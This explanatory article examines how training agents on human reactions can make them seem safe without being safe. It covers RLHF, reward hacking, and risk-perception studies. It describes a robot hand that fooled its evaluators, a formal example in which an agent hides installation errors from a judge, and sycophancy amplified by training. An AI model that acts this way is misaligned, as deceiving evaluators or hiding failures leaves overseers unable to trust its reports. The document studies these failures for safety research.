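# Training agents to feel safe to humans versus training them to be safe

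## Feeling safe and being safe as training goals

Engineers train many artificial agents, from robot arms to chatbots, by adjusting their behaviour to increase a number called a reward. For some agents, the reward depends on how people rate the agent, whether they stop it, or how fast their hearts beat when it comes near. Training then pushes the agent to make people perceive less danger, and the engineers hope that the actual danger will fall as well. But it can also reassure people without making them any safer. In an early example of a similar failure, a simulated robot hand learned to appear successful at its task without doing it.

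In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training agents from human comparisons. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the one closer to the goal, and the agent learned to behave in ways that people would pick. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that on screen it seemed to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

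OpenAI described policies that "trick the evaluators", but this required no intention to deceive. People preferred clips in which the hand looked right, and training made the movements that produced such clips more frequent. The case is weak evidence because the post does not report how often the behaviour arose, the main text of the accompanying conference paper leaves it out, and nobody was in danger. It is useful because every part of the mechanism is visible.

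### Three meanings of "safe"

Actual risk is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, whether or not anyone notices it. Perceived risk is how dangerous a situation seems to a person, as measured by ratings, actions or bodily signals. Roboticists more often use the term "perceived safety", which they usually define a little more broadly. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 114 papers, adopts a definition that combines the level of danger a user perceives with the user's level of comfort. Including comfort matters for training because a robot that moves more smoothly may score better while remaining just as likely to hit someone.

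Perceived risk also varies from person to person. Rubagotti and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot arm adapted its timing to participants, and some perceived this as safe and others as unsafe. To address such differences, *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) adds a personal parameter to a conventional safety measure based on quantities such as distance and speed.

Robotics has a third notion, normative safety, which means compliance with standards and good practice. *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, Linard's course slides from KTH, illustrates the three notions with a car's collision avoidance system. Fitting a new sensor is a matter of normative safety. Counting accidents with and without the sensor shows whether actual risk fell. Perceived safety is whether people trust the system, which depends partly on how often it raises needless alarms.

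Highway engineers similarly distinguish between meeting design criteria and being safe. Under *Nominal and Substantive Safety*, guidance from a US highway agency, a 12-foot Interstate lane meets the width criterion and an 11-foot lane does not. Yet narrowing a lane by a foot changes the danger incrementally rather than turning a safe road into an unsafe one. To learn the real effect, engineers need data on the frequency, type and severity of crashes over a period long enough to give confidence in the figures, as the companion page *Substantive Safety* describes.

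That wait is a large part of why people who train agents look for quicker signals. A machine can check compliance with a standard at once, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that ISO 26262 and SOTIF, two safety standards for road vehicles, contain no definition of safety that a designer could turn into a reward for driving. For humanoid robots, IEEE (2025), the engineering standards body, still lists perceived safety as needing new guidance.

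### How a reward shapes behaviour

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a real car, a small electric Renault, on a 250-metre stretch of road. Several times a second, a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, used a camera image and the car's speed and steering angle to set a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward was the car's forward speed, and a run ended when the safety driver took control, so the total reward for a run was the distance the car covered before a human stepped in. The learning algorithm changed the policy to increase that total, and after a handful of runs the car could follow its lane.

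If $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the total reward for a run is $G = \sum_t R_t$, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected $G$. Anything $R_t$ leaves out affects the search only if it correlates with something $R_t$ includes.

The reward that Kendall and colleagues used has no term for crashes. The total stopped growing when a person decided to take the wheel, so it is a reaction reward, meaning one that a designer computes from how people respond to the agent. By contrast, *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a formula that adds points for speed and progress along the lane, subtracts points for straying from the lane's centre, and penalizes collisions and leaving the road. The collision penalty applies whether or not anybody was frightened.

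Reward formulas can be flawed too, and human judgement can produce better results. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications and judged that at least 13 rewarded a supposed technique of good driving instead of its results. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. It found the result more elegant than the backflip produced by a formula its researchers had spent two hours writing.

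Nobody can judge every moment of an agent's practice, which may run to thousands of hours. The 2017 method therefore used a reward model, a network that learns to predict human reactions and then supplies the reward in people's absence. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and needed their verdicts on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. They assumed that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

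$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the rewards the model predicts, summed over each clip. Equal sums give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting its predictions until these probabilities match the choices people made. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. That takes care of occasional slips. It does nothing about a mistake that every judge makes for the same reason, such as looking through the same camera.

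The standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models uses the same method, with pairs of written answers in place of clips. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes its weak point as a gap between the objective developers have in mind and the proxy that training can measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy without achieving what the designers meant it to measure, as the hand did. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with no human judge: a robot rewarded for the height of a red block's bottom face flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Kendall and colleagues pointed to a possible hack for the car. A policy might build up distance by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. The safety driver would then have no reason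 to intervene, even though the car had not learned to turn right.

### What reactions register, and when

Rewards based on human reactions use people's stated judgements, actions or bodily signals. These sources differ in what they can detect and in when they arrive relative to the harm.

Stated judgements are ratings and comparisons. A participant may place a feeling between "anxious" and "relaxed" on a questionnaire, or watch sample runs of a robot and comment on them. Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022) used comments of this kind in *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with the stated aim of obtaining policies that people perceive as safe. A judgement can cover anything the person noticed, understood and remembers, including a broken traffic rule that frightened nobody. It normally comes after the event, so a passenger who rates a whole trip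 can take account of a collision on the way. Someone comparing two-second clips doesn't know about a collision that happens ten seconds later. Some experimenters have shortened the delay with handheld devices on which people report their comfort during the encounter. Linard cautions that people who say they would trust a system completely do not always act that way.

Actions include taking the wheel, pressing stop, keeping one's distance from a robot and clicking a thumbs-up. An intervention is useful only if it comes before the harm, so it records a forecast. It also prevents anyone from checking that forecast, because once the safety driver has braked, nobody learns what the car would have done. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person watches a few runs and stops the robot when they believe it has become unsafe. The method then builds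 a warning system that reproduces the person's stops, with a limit on the share it may miss. That limit covers only agreement with the person, so if the person overlooks a hazard, the warning system will probably overlook it too.

Actions can also be ambiguous. Kendall and colleagues had to build an "undo" function for runs that ended for reasons unrelated to bad driving, such as when another motorist wanted to use the road. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's medical advice usually comes within minutes, before the advice has helped or hurt anyone.

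Bodily signals include pulse, breathing, gaze direction, brain waves and skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. They can be measured as an event unfolds, sometimes before the harm occurs, and people cannot easily fake them. Some experimenters have therefore trained agents directly on pulse and brain signals. According to Rubagotti and colleagues, skin conductance responds faster than heart rate, but tensing a muscle disturbs it, so it is awkward to use when a person and robot work together. It is also easier to tell from bodily signals how strongly a person is aroused than why. In one series of experiments with a moving robot arm, researchers expected the activity of the frowning muscle to distinguish unpleasant feelings from pleasant ones, but it was uninformative.

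In *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2022) had 27 people play a quiz game with a robot that sometimes misbehaved. Pulse-type signals predicted how safe the participants felt better than their facial expressions did. The researchers checked the predictions against the participants' own ratings, so the result is about how well the signals measure a feeling. The study could not test whether they predict injuries, because the quiz game didn't involve any.

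All these reactions depend on some cue reaching the person. When the person sees only part of what the agent did or caused, which is called partial observability, no questionnaire or sensor can supply the missing information.

### When feeling and fact disagree

Feeling and fact combine in four ways, all of them familiar from daily life.

| | People feel safe | People feel unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual risk is low** | Riding in a well-maintained lift | Sitting in an airliner during ordinary turbulence |
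| **Actual risk is high** | Sleeping in a warm room while a faulty boiler leaks carbon monoxide | Sliding on ice towards a busy junction |

In the lift and ice examples, people's reactions accurately reflect how safe they are, so rewarding an agent based on those reactions makes its policy safer. Much ordinary danger is probably like the ice, which is why a safety driver's interventions could teach a car to stay in its lane.

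Turbulence is an example of something that causes needless fear. Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues give an example from robotics, in which a robot carrying a sharp tool may be physically safe by design but still feel dangerous to a person working near it. An agent that learns from such fear becomes too timid or slow, or keeps further away than it has to. It can also become less safe. If hard braking is the safest response to a child running into the road but passengers hate it, training on their ratings discourages the agent from braking hard. Still, needless fear is easy to notice because people complain, and somebody can compare their complaints with the injury record.

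Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, so a person sleeping in a room full of it reacts exactly as they would in a safe one. Feeling safe while being unsafe is the hardest combination to correct from people's reactions alone, because the reactions contain no sign of the danger. Collecting more of them only reinforces the reward model's error.

The problem is worse when harm is rare, even if everyone can recognize the harm once it happens. Suppose that a driving policy drives smoothly and pleasantly but follows other cars too closely, and crashes once in 10,000 trips. In a sample of 1,000 rated trips, there is a 90% chance of no crash at all. If every calm trip earns five stars and every crash one star, the crashes lower the long-run average from 5 to 4.9996. If the policy's average is not yet perfect, braking slightly more gently could easily raise it by more than the crashes lower it.

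Training also makes unnoticed dangers a growing share of those that remain, because the agent loses reward for dangers that people notice, and these tend to disappear. Total risk may still be falling. This becomes a problem when hiding a danger, or moving it out of view, is easier than removing it, as it was easier for the hand to cover the ball than to grip it. Formal work on hidden states specifies when this pressure raises actual risk.

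Nobody could ever have learned from the judges' approval that the hand was holding nothing. Someone had to check the scene in another way, which is easy in a simulator. For a car that follows too closely, the equivalent check is a crash record, which takes years and many millions of kilometres to build up.

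## Formal results: when optimising human reactions raises real risk

The people who judged the robot hand saw it through one camera and had to guess what the camera didn't show. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF rewards when judges have to guess like this.

### What happened and what the judge believes happened

Let $s$ stand for everything that happens in one run of the agent. The return $G(s)$ is the total reward the run deserves by the judge's own standards. The judge sees only an observation $O(s)$, such as a video or a log file, and different runs can produce the same observation. So the judge forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$, the probability they give to each run $s'$ that might lie behind what they saw. The return as it looks to the judge is the average over those possibilities:

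$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

The learning algorithm treats the judge's choices as if the judge had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant that doesn't affect training. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, whereas the judge would want the policy with the highest average $G$, written $J(\pi)$.

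A run worth 3 that looks worth 5 has an overestimation error of 2, and a run worth 5 that looks worth 3 has an underestimation error of 2. Averaging each error over all the runs a policy produces gives $\bar{E}^{+}$ and $\bar{E}^{-}$, and for every policy

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi)$$

A policy can therefore look better because it achieves more, because people overestimate it more, or because they underestimate it less.

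Lang and colleagues define two failures, both relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the reference and has a larger average overestimation error. As with the robot hand, "deceptive" refers to the false beliefs that result and doesn't imply intention. A policy shows overjustification if it has a smaller average underestimation error than the reference but a lower true value, because the agent gave up something useful to make a good impression. They give the example of a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

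They proved that these are the only ways to fail. If a policy is best by human reactions but not truly best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is truly best but not best by reactions. The reaction-optimal policy has the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and the lower $J$, so its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. That difference equals $\bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$, so its overestimation error $\bar{E}^{+}$ must be larger, its underestimation error $\bar{E}^{-}$ must be smaller, or both.

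Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can look best only if the judge's error favours it by at least as much as it loses in true value.

The theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, so the same run always produces the same view. It also assumes that judges are Boltzmann-rational, choosing the better-looking run more often as the apparent gap grows, on the same curve as in the 2017 method. Lang and colleagues concede that real people don't behave like this, but expect practical problems to be at least as bad. Their expectation is plausible but unproven, since real judges can also ask questions and inspect things, which the model leaves out.

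The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they occur. Not every failure raises actual risk, because $G$ includes everything the judge cares about, not just safety. The student who over-explains, for example, wastes an hour but doesn't put anyone in danger.

### A hidden installation error

In the paper's main worked example, an agent installs software while a judge reads the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. Success earns 10 more points and failure loses 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The judge dislikes hidden failures, so they lose a further $r$ points.

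Suppose the installation works half the time and $r = 1$. When the log mentions only the drivers, the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent stopped there and a 50% chance that it hid a failure.

| After installing the drivers | True value $J$ | Value as it looks $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA, log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

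Logging errors has the highest true value, but the judge rates hiding them highest. A hidden failure has a total value of −5, but the judge values it at −2 because, from what the judge can see, the agent may just have stopped. Averaged over successes and failures, the overestimation error is 1.5 points, which exceeds the 0.5-point loss in true value from hiding errors.

Let $p_H$ be the judge's suspicion that a silent log conceals a failure. Training selects the hidden-error policy whenever

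$$p_H < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With $r = 1$, the judge has to be more than 83% sure of concealment before honest logging scores higher. If hidden failures carry an extra 20-point penalty, 20% suspicion is enough. Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated judge's choices in this small world, and the learned policy switched exactly at the derived threshold. This confirms the derivation but is not evidence about people.

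Making the judge more suspicious doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so that stopping is truly best, and the judge is 90% sure that silence means concealment. Stopping is worth 1 point, but the judge scores it at −4.4. An openly logged attempt is worth −2.5, and the judge scores it correctly. Training therefore selects an installation that will probably fail, because the open log proves that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it resembles a robot becoming slow or timid because of needless fear. When the success rate is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because a silent failure produces the same log as stopping and a success looks better.

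Giving the algorithm an exact description of the judge's beliefs restored the best policy in three of four simulated cases. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without the error-hiding instruction, so the algorithm could not learn from the judge's choices how to value the two separately.

The problem disappears if the judge knows exactly which policy produced the run and reasons perfectly about probabilities, because then $J_{\text{obs}} = J$ for every policy. A judge who knows that the agent always tries CUDA and always hides errors will interpret a silent log as a failure, so the agent gains nothing by hiding them. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and training makes it harder to achieve because the policy keeps changing while the judge's beliefs about it may not.

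### How training enlarges a small bias

The theorem concerns the policy that looks best. Language model developers usually stop well short of that policy by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived a formula for which behaviours increase during this limited optimisation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, but the formula covers any behaviour.

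The ideal result of such training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is now the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the training pressure, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If $g$ is 1 for answers that show a behaviour and 0 for the rest, the share of such answers changes by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

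with both quantities computed on the starting model's answers. The behaviour grows exactly when the covariance is positive, in other words when answers that show it carry more than their share of the weight $e^{\beta r}$. Under light pressure, it is enough to compare averages. Sycophancy grows if answers that agree with a user's false belief earn more on average than answers that correct it.

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and agreeing scores one point more than correcting it. The agreement rate rises to 54% at $\beta = 1$ and to 76% at $\beta = 2$. If correcting scores the extra point instead, the rate falls to 14% at $\beta = 1$. If the model never agrees at the start, the rate stays at zero.

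The reward gap comes from the preference data. Shapira and colleagues proved that, when judges' choices fit the reward model's formula, agreeing answers receive higher reward on average exactly when the average log-odds of judges preferring them to correcting answers is positive. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.) Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a negative average. For example, there might be ten equally likely agreeing answers and one correction. Judges prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, a log-odds of about 0.41, but they find the tenth alarming and prefer it only 1% of the time, a log-odds of −4.6. The average is then slightly negative, so very light training makes agreement slightly rarer.

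The direction reverses under stronger training. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, it agrees 57% of the time at $\beta = 1$. Training has almost eliminated the alarming answer and made the nine pleasant ones more common. Shapira and colleagues warn that such reversals can happen because stronger training gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers. For safety, this means that training on people's strong reactions to blatant errors may remove those errors and leave more of the agreeable ones.

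To see how often reward models favour agreement over correction, the researchers took a set of questions in which the user had signalled a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, so optimising the reward made the model more truthful on most questions. The exact share may not carry over to commercial systems, whose reward models are private.

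### What judges expect the agent to do next

A judge who sees everything in a clip still has to guess what would happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone who believes the car will drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road. If the car trained on that preference drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

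They also proved that if a judge misjudges the value of an action in one situation by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 100 times the misjudgement. The proof covers only noiseless preferences and policies that store a separate choice for every situation, so it shows how large the loss could be rather than how large it usually is.

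In a simulated grid with two cliff squares, agents took random steps a fixed share of the time. When half the steps were random, a simulated judge who knew this produced an average return of −7.4. A judge who assumed perfect control produced −8.5, because the agent learned to walk near the cliffs. Underrating the agent also lowered the return. When the agent had perfect control, a judge who assumed that half its steps were random cut the return from 7.9 to 3.5. Accurate beliefs did not always give the best result, since the judge who assumed perfect control did best when 10% of steps were random.

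Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs affect real judges. They gathered data from 259 people in three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each pair showing a quicker and a more cautious version of legal driving. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairings of one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one about 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw good driving.

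Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers analysed 46 people per group after attention checks and balancing, and counted only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. The result is therefore evidence that beliefs influence preferences, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and nobody trained a car on these answers. If the effect is real, an impressive demonstration could make judges more tolerant of narrow margins in the clips they rate, and training on their ratings would then teach the car to leave narrow margins.

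### Two driving styles

The software installation fails often enough for a judge to learn about failures. Crashes as rare as the tailgating car's may not appear in the ratings at all, which matters when training selects between two driving styles.

Suppose driving style A never makes passengers uneasy and crashes once in 10,000 trips. Style B makes passengers uneasy on 5% of trips and crashes once in 100,000. If the crashes are equally severe, A's actual risk is ten times B's. The reward is −1 for each uneasy trip and $-C$ for each crash.

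A crashes as rarely as that car, so 1,000 rated trips again have a 90% chance of containing no crash. A then scores 0, while B scores about −50. So nine times out of ten the sample favours the more dangerous style, however heavily a crash would have counted. In expectation, B wins only if

$$\frac{C}{10{,}000} > 0.05 + \frac{C}{100{,}000}$$

which means that a crash has to cost more than about 556 uneasy trips. Setting $C$ at 1,000 makes B better on average, but 90% of samples of 1,000 trips will still favour A. It takes about 30,000 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of A's crashes.

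More data will not help if the scale is too short. If unease lowers a five-star rating by one star, a crash can lower it by at most four, so A wins even with unlimited ratings. Comparisons have a practical limit too. If people prefer a calm trip to an uneasy one 73% of the time, unease lowers a trip's score by one point. If nobody chose the crash in ten thousand comparisons with an uneasy trip, that would be good evidence of a gap of about nine points, far below 556.

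The same arithmetic explains how training can remove useful warnings. Suppose that B is A with an alarm that sounds on 5% of trips and tells the person at the wheel to pay attention. Per 100,000 trips, the alarm sounds 5,000 times and prevents 9 crashes, so each alarm has about a 1 in 556 chance of preventing a crash. The other 555 alarms are unpleasant and prevent nothing, and the one that works looks exactly like them because no crash happens.

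If each alarm lowers the reward by one point and nobody credits it with preventing a crash, the amplification formula applies. A policy that initially sounds the alarm on half of the occasions that call for it will sound it on 27% of them at $\beta = 1$ and on 5% at $\beta = 3$. Passengers will feel safer, and the crash rate will move towards that of A. Training will preserve the alarm if people value the information more than they dislike the interruption, for example because they learn afterwards why it sounded. A reward computed from their pulse would not capture that judgement.

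### Five conditions for reassuring but hazardous behaviour

These results suggest five conditions under which a reaction reward produces behaviour that reassures people and endangers somebody:

1. The cues people react to diverge from the hazard.
2. The agent can change the cues without changing the hazard.
3. The harm is rare or comes after the rating.
4. The harm falls on someone other than the rater.
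5. Reassurance lowers the person's own vigilance.

Training favours dangerous behaviour that reassures people only if the cues they rely on diverge from the actual danger and the agent can exploit the difference. Even then, prompt and frequent harm to the raters would usually correct the reward, so the harm also has to be rare, delayed or suffered by someone else. By contrast, a loss of human vigilance can raise the actual risk even when the agent's behaviour stays the same or improves.

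Divergence between human ratings and actual safety matters only if it changes which policy ranks highest. If passengers dislike all self-driving cars and take a point off every trip, the ranking stays the same. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which an action looks better than it is but is still the best one available. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) locates the classic danger in cases where a bad output gets a higher reward than the output that is actually best, and adds that a smaller overestimate can still slow training by keeping the policy near a bad output.

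Good agreement between reward and quality before training does not guarantee that training will improve quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two common answers, each with a 49% probability, and a rare one with a 2% probability. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant score. It correlates positively with quality across the starting answers, but the rare answer earns the highest reward, mainly through the irrelevant score, and training makes that answer common. The first condition fails if reactions track the hazard across everything the agent might learn to do, including things it rarely does at the start. Rating studies give some idea of which dangers people track.

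Whether the agent can manipulate the cues depends on its options. Without the error-hiding instruction, the software agent in the table can only stop or log its errors, and logging scores 3.5 while stopping scores −2. OpenAI's white lines similarly made it harder to look successful without gripping the object. The condition also fails when one action changes both how safe people feel and how safe they are. For example, a robot arm with a one-metre reach that stays two metres from people may calm them, and it cannot hit them.

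Frequent, immediate harm is much easier to learn from. If style A crashed once in 50 trips, 1,000 trips would contain about 20 crashes, and a crash would need to count only as much as 2.5 uneasy trips for B to score better. Even a five-star scale can express that difference. Delayed harm is as hard to learn from as rare harm if people give their rating before the harm appears, as with the thumbs-up for medical advice. Waiting for the outcome before asking for the rating removes this obstacle but slows training.

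The theorem doesn't cover harm to outsiders, because $G$ represents the judge's own standards. Judges can see everything, make no mistakes and still reward a policy that hurts people they don't care about. If passengers bear only a tenth of the harm from a crash and pedestrians bear the rest, the passengers' ratings favour B only if the total harm exceeds that of 5,560 uneasy trips. This result no longer holds if raters care about outsiders as much as themselves, or if the people exposed to the danger do some of the rating.

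Vigilance matters when a person can still prevent the harm. Let $h$ be the rate at which the agent makes dangerous mistakes and $v$ the share that the person catches, so that the accident rate is $h(1 - v)$. Suppose that training halves the mistakes but also reassures the person, who now catches 70% of them instead of 90%. The accident rate then rises from $0.10h$ to $0.15h$. In this example, accidents rise whenever the person catches fewer than 80% of the mistakes. This effect does not apply to a back-seat passenger with no controls, who cannot prevent accidents anyway. Researchers call it risk compensation when people become less cautious because they feel better protected, and crash records offer evidence of how strong the effect is in practice.

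A reward based on human reactions did no harm when the small Renault learned to stay in its lane. On that task, driving further without an intervention from the safety driver meant driving better. The safety driver sat in the car, had the job of watching the road, and could see the car drift, so the car could appear to stay in its lane only by staying in it. Drifting was also frequent at first and became visible within seconds.

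## Rating studies: which dangers people feel and which they miss

Beyond simple tasks such as lane-keeping, a reaction reward works only if people notice the dangers. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people do, at first by comparing people's judgements with death statistics. Road researchers later made similar comparisons for individual bends, bridges and junctions.

### Causes of death, dread and liking

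Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked American students and members of the League of Women Voters about 41 causes of death. Some participants saw pairs of causes and said which killed more people. Others learned the yearly toll of one cause, such as the roughly 50,000 deaths in motor vehicle accidents, and estimated the rest. The estimates rose with the true figures, but too slowly, so people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Estimates also differed widely between some causes with similar death tolls. Participants ranked tornadoes above asthma, which killed about 20 times as many people, and gave homicide and stroke similar tolls, though stroke killed about 11 times as many.

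Lichtenstein and colleagues traced these errors to how often people hear about a cause of death and how easily they remember or imagine it. Telling participants about the bias and asking them to avoid it did not help. People who collect ratings to train an agent therefore can't count on better instructions to remove such errors.

People mean more by "risk" than the number of deaths. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reviews studies in which people rated hazards on scales such as how voluntary, controllable or familiar they are. Ratings of 81 hazards on 18 such scales mostly reduced to two factors. The first, "dread risk", combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The second, "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to do harm. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people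 judged it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' judgements followed expected yearly deaths much more closely. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies and X-rays as 22nd, while a group of experts ranked them 20th and seventh.

Slovic answered those who dismissed the public as ignorant by arguing that lay judgements include legitimate concerns that death counts leave out, such as whether a hazard could kill thousands at once and whether those exposed to it agreed to it. The potential to kill thousands at once is also part of the actual risk. A short accident record contains little information about rare catastrophes, so dread may be a better guide to them. A lack of consent or fairness is a reason to object to a hazard, but it doesn't make the hazard more likely to kill. So a gap between ratings and death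 counts doesn't by itself prove a mistake. Slovic's argument doesn't apply to the answers about tornadoes and asthma, though, because Lichtenstein and colleagues had asked only about frequency.

Liking something also lowers the risk people see in it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues tested this in 2000 with short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. When a text described a technology's benefits as high, readers tended to judge its risks as lower, although the text contained nothing about risk. This link grew stronger when people had to answer quickly. If the same holds for agents, training could improve a chatbot's or robot's safety ratings by making it more pleasant, without making it any less dangerous.

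### Rating a road moment by moment

In *What's the Risk?*, Charlton, Starkey and colleagues (2014) recorded how safe people felt in a situation close to real driving, which is very different from asking them to guess how many people die of asthma. The researchers filmed rural New Zealand highways from the driver's viewpoint and made 36 clips of 45 seconds each. Sixty-nine licensed drivers watched the clips on a large screen from the driver's seat of a real car. They steered as if they were driving while continuously moving a thumbwheel to show how safe they felt, from as much at ease as in a parked car to in immediate danger of a serious accident.

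The researchers measured objective risk with a score that New Zealand's road assessment programme calculates for every 100 metres of highway. It combines 13 design features, including bends, gradient, lane width, and how close and dangerous roadside objects are. The score grades danger more finely than a check against design standards, but it is a prediction based on the road's design, not a count of crashes.

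Across the 77 points analysed, the drivers' average ratings hardly correlated with the design score (r = 0.08). When the researchers left out the 20 intersections, the correlation rose to 0.77. The drivers rated intersections as only moderately risky, although by the design score some were among the most dangerous places in the film. The researchers had added those 20 points specifically for their high scores, so the 0.08 doesn't measure how well drivers judge roads in general.

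Ratings and road scores have no common unit, so "overrated" here means a place lay clearly above the trend for the other places. All the overrated places had bends, narrow lanes or wire rope barriers. Every place with narrow shoulders, ditches or power poles close to the road was underrated.

A second experiment, which tracked the eye movements of ten people, suggests that people underrate roadside hazards because they seldom look at them. As a row of poles moved past on a straight road, the viewers' average gaze stayed near the middle of the road. None of them looked at a prominent ditch, but many looked at a sign warning of a bend. Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, since people also underrated roadside hazards in still photographs, which they could study for as long as they liked. Fourteen other people then drove part of the route in a real car, and none of them mentioned poles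 or ditches when they explained their ratings afterwards.

Charlton and colleagues offer separate explanations for why drivers underrate poles and intersections. A pole makes leaving the road more likely to be fatal but no more likely to happen, and drivers seem to respond to the chance of a crash more than to its severity. An intersection does make a crash more likely, but driving straight through an empty one takes no extra skill. Drivers may partly judge risk by how hard the car is to control, which would also explain why they rate bends as so risky.

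Five of the 13 design features (bends, lane width, shoulder width, gradient, and whether a barrier separated the two directions of traffic) together explained 78.5% of the variation in average ratings. Bends alone explained 53%. Shoulder width is also among the underrated hazards, so people apparently took some account of it but gave it less weight than it has in the road score.

Suppose an engineer rewarded a self-driving car with ratings like these, plus something for making progress. The car would learn to slow down for bends, which is useful. It would not learn to slow down beside a row of poles, because that would reduce its progress without making passengers feel safer. The car would go fastest where passengers notice the least danger, including some stretches where leaving the road is most likely to kill them.

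### How closely ratings follow the danger

Other studies in which drivers rated real roads found anything from a weak to a strong relationship. Charlton and colleagues describe two of the earlier ones. Watts and Quimby (1980) had 60 drivers rate a 16-mile rural route in Britain and compared the ratings with crash data, adjusted for the drivers' speeds. Kanellaidis and Dimitropoulos (1994) had 34 drivers rate five curves on a main road in Athens. The most recent study, *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads* (Starkey and Charlton, 2020), used 13 places from the New Zealand study.

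| Study | Who rated | Measure of objective risk | Places | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts and Quimby | Drivers on the road | Crashes and speeds | 16-mile route | 0.37 |
| Kanellaidis and Dimitropoulos | Drivers on the road | Design features | 5 curves | 0.78 |
| Charlton and colleagues | Drivers watching video | Design features | 57, no intersections | 0.77 |
| Starkey and Charlton | Drivers on the road | Design features | 13 | 0.28 |
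| Starkey and Charlton | Passengers on the road | Design features | 13 | 0.37 |
| Starkey and Charlton | People watching video | Design features | 13 | 0.53 |

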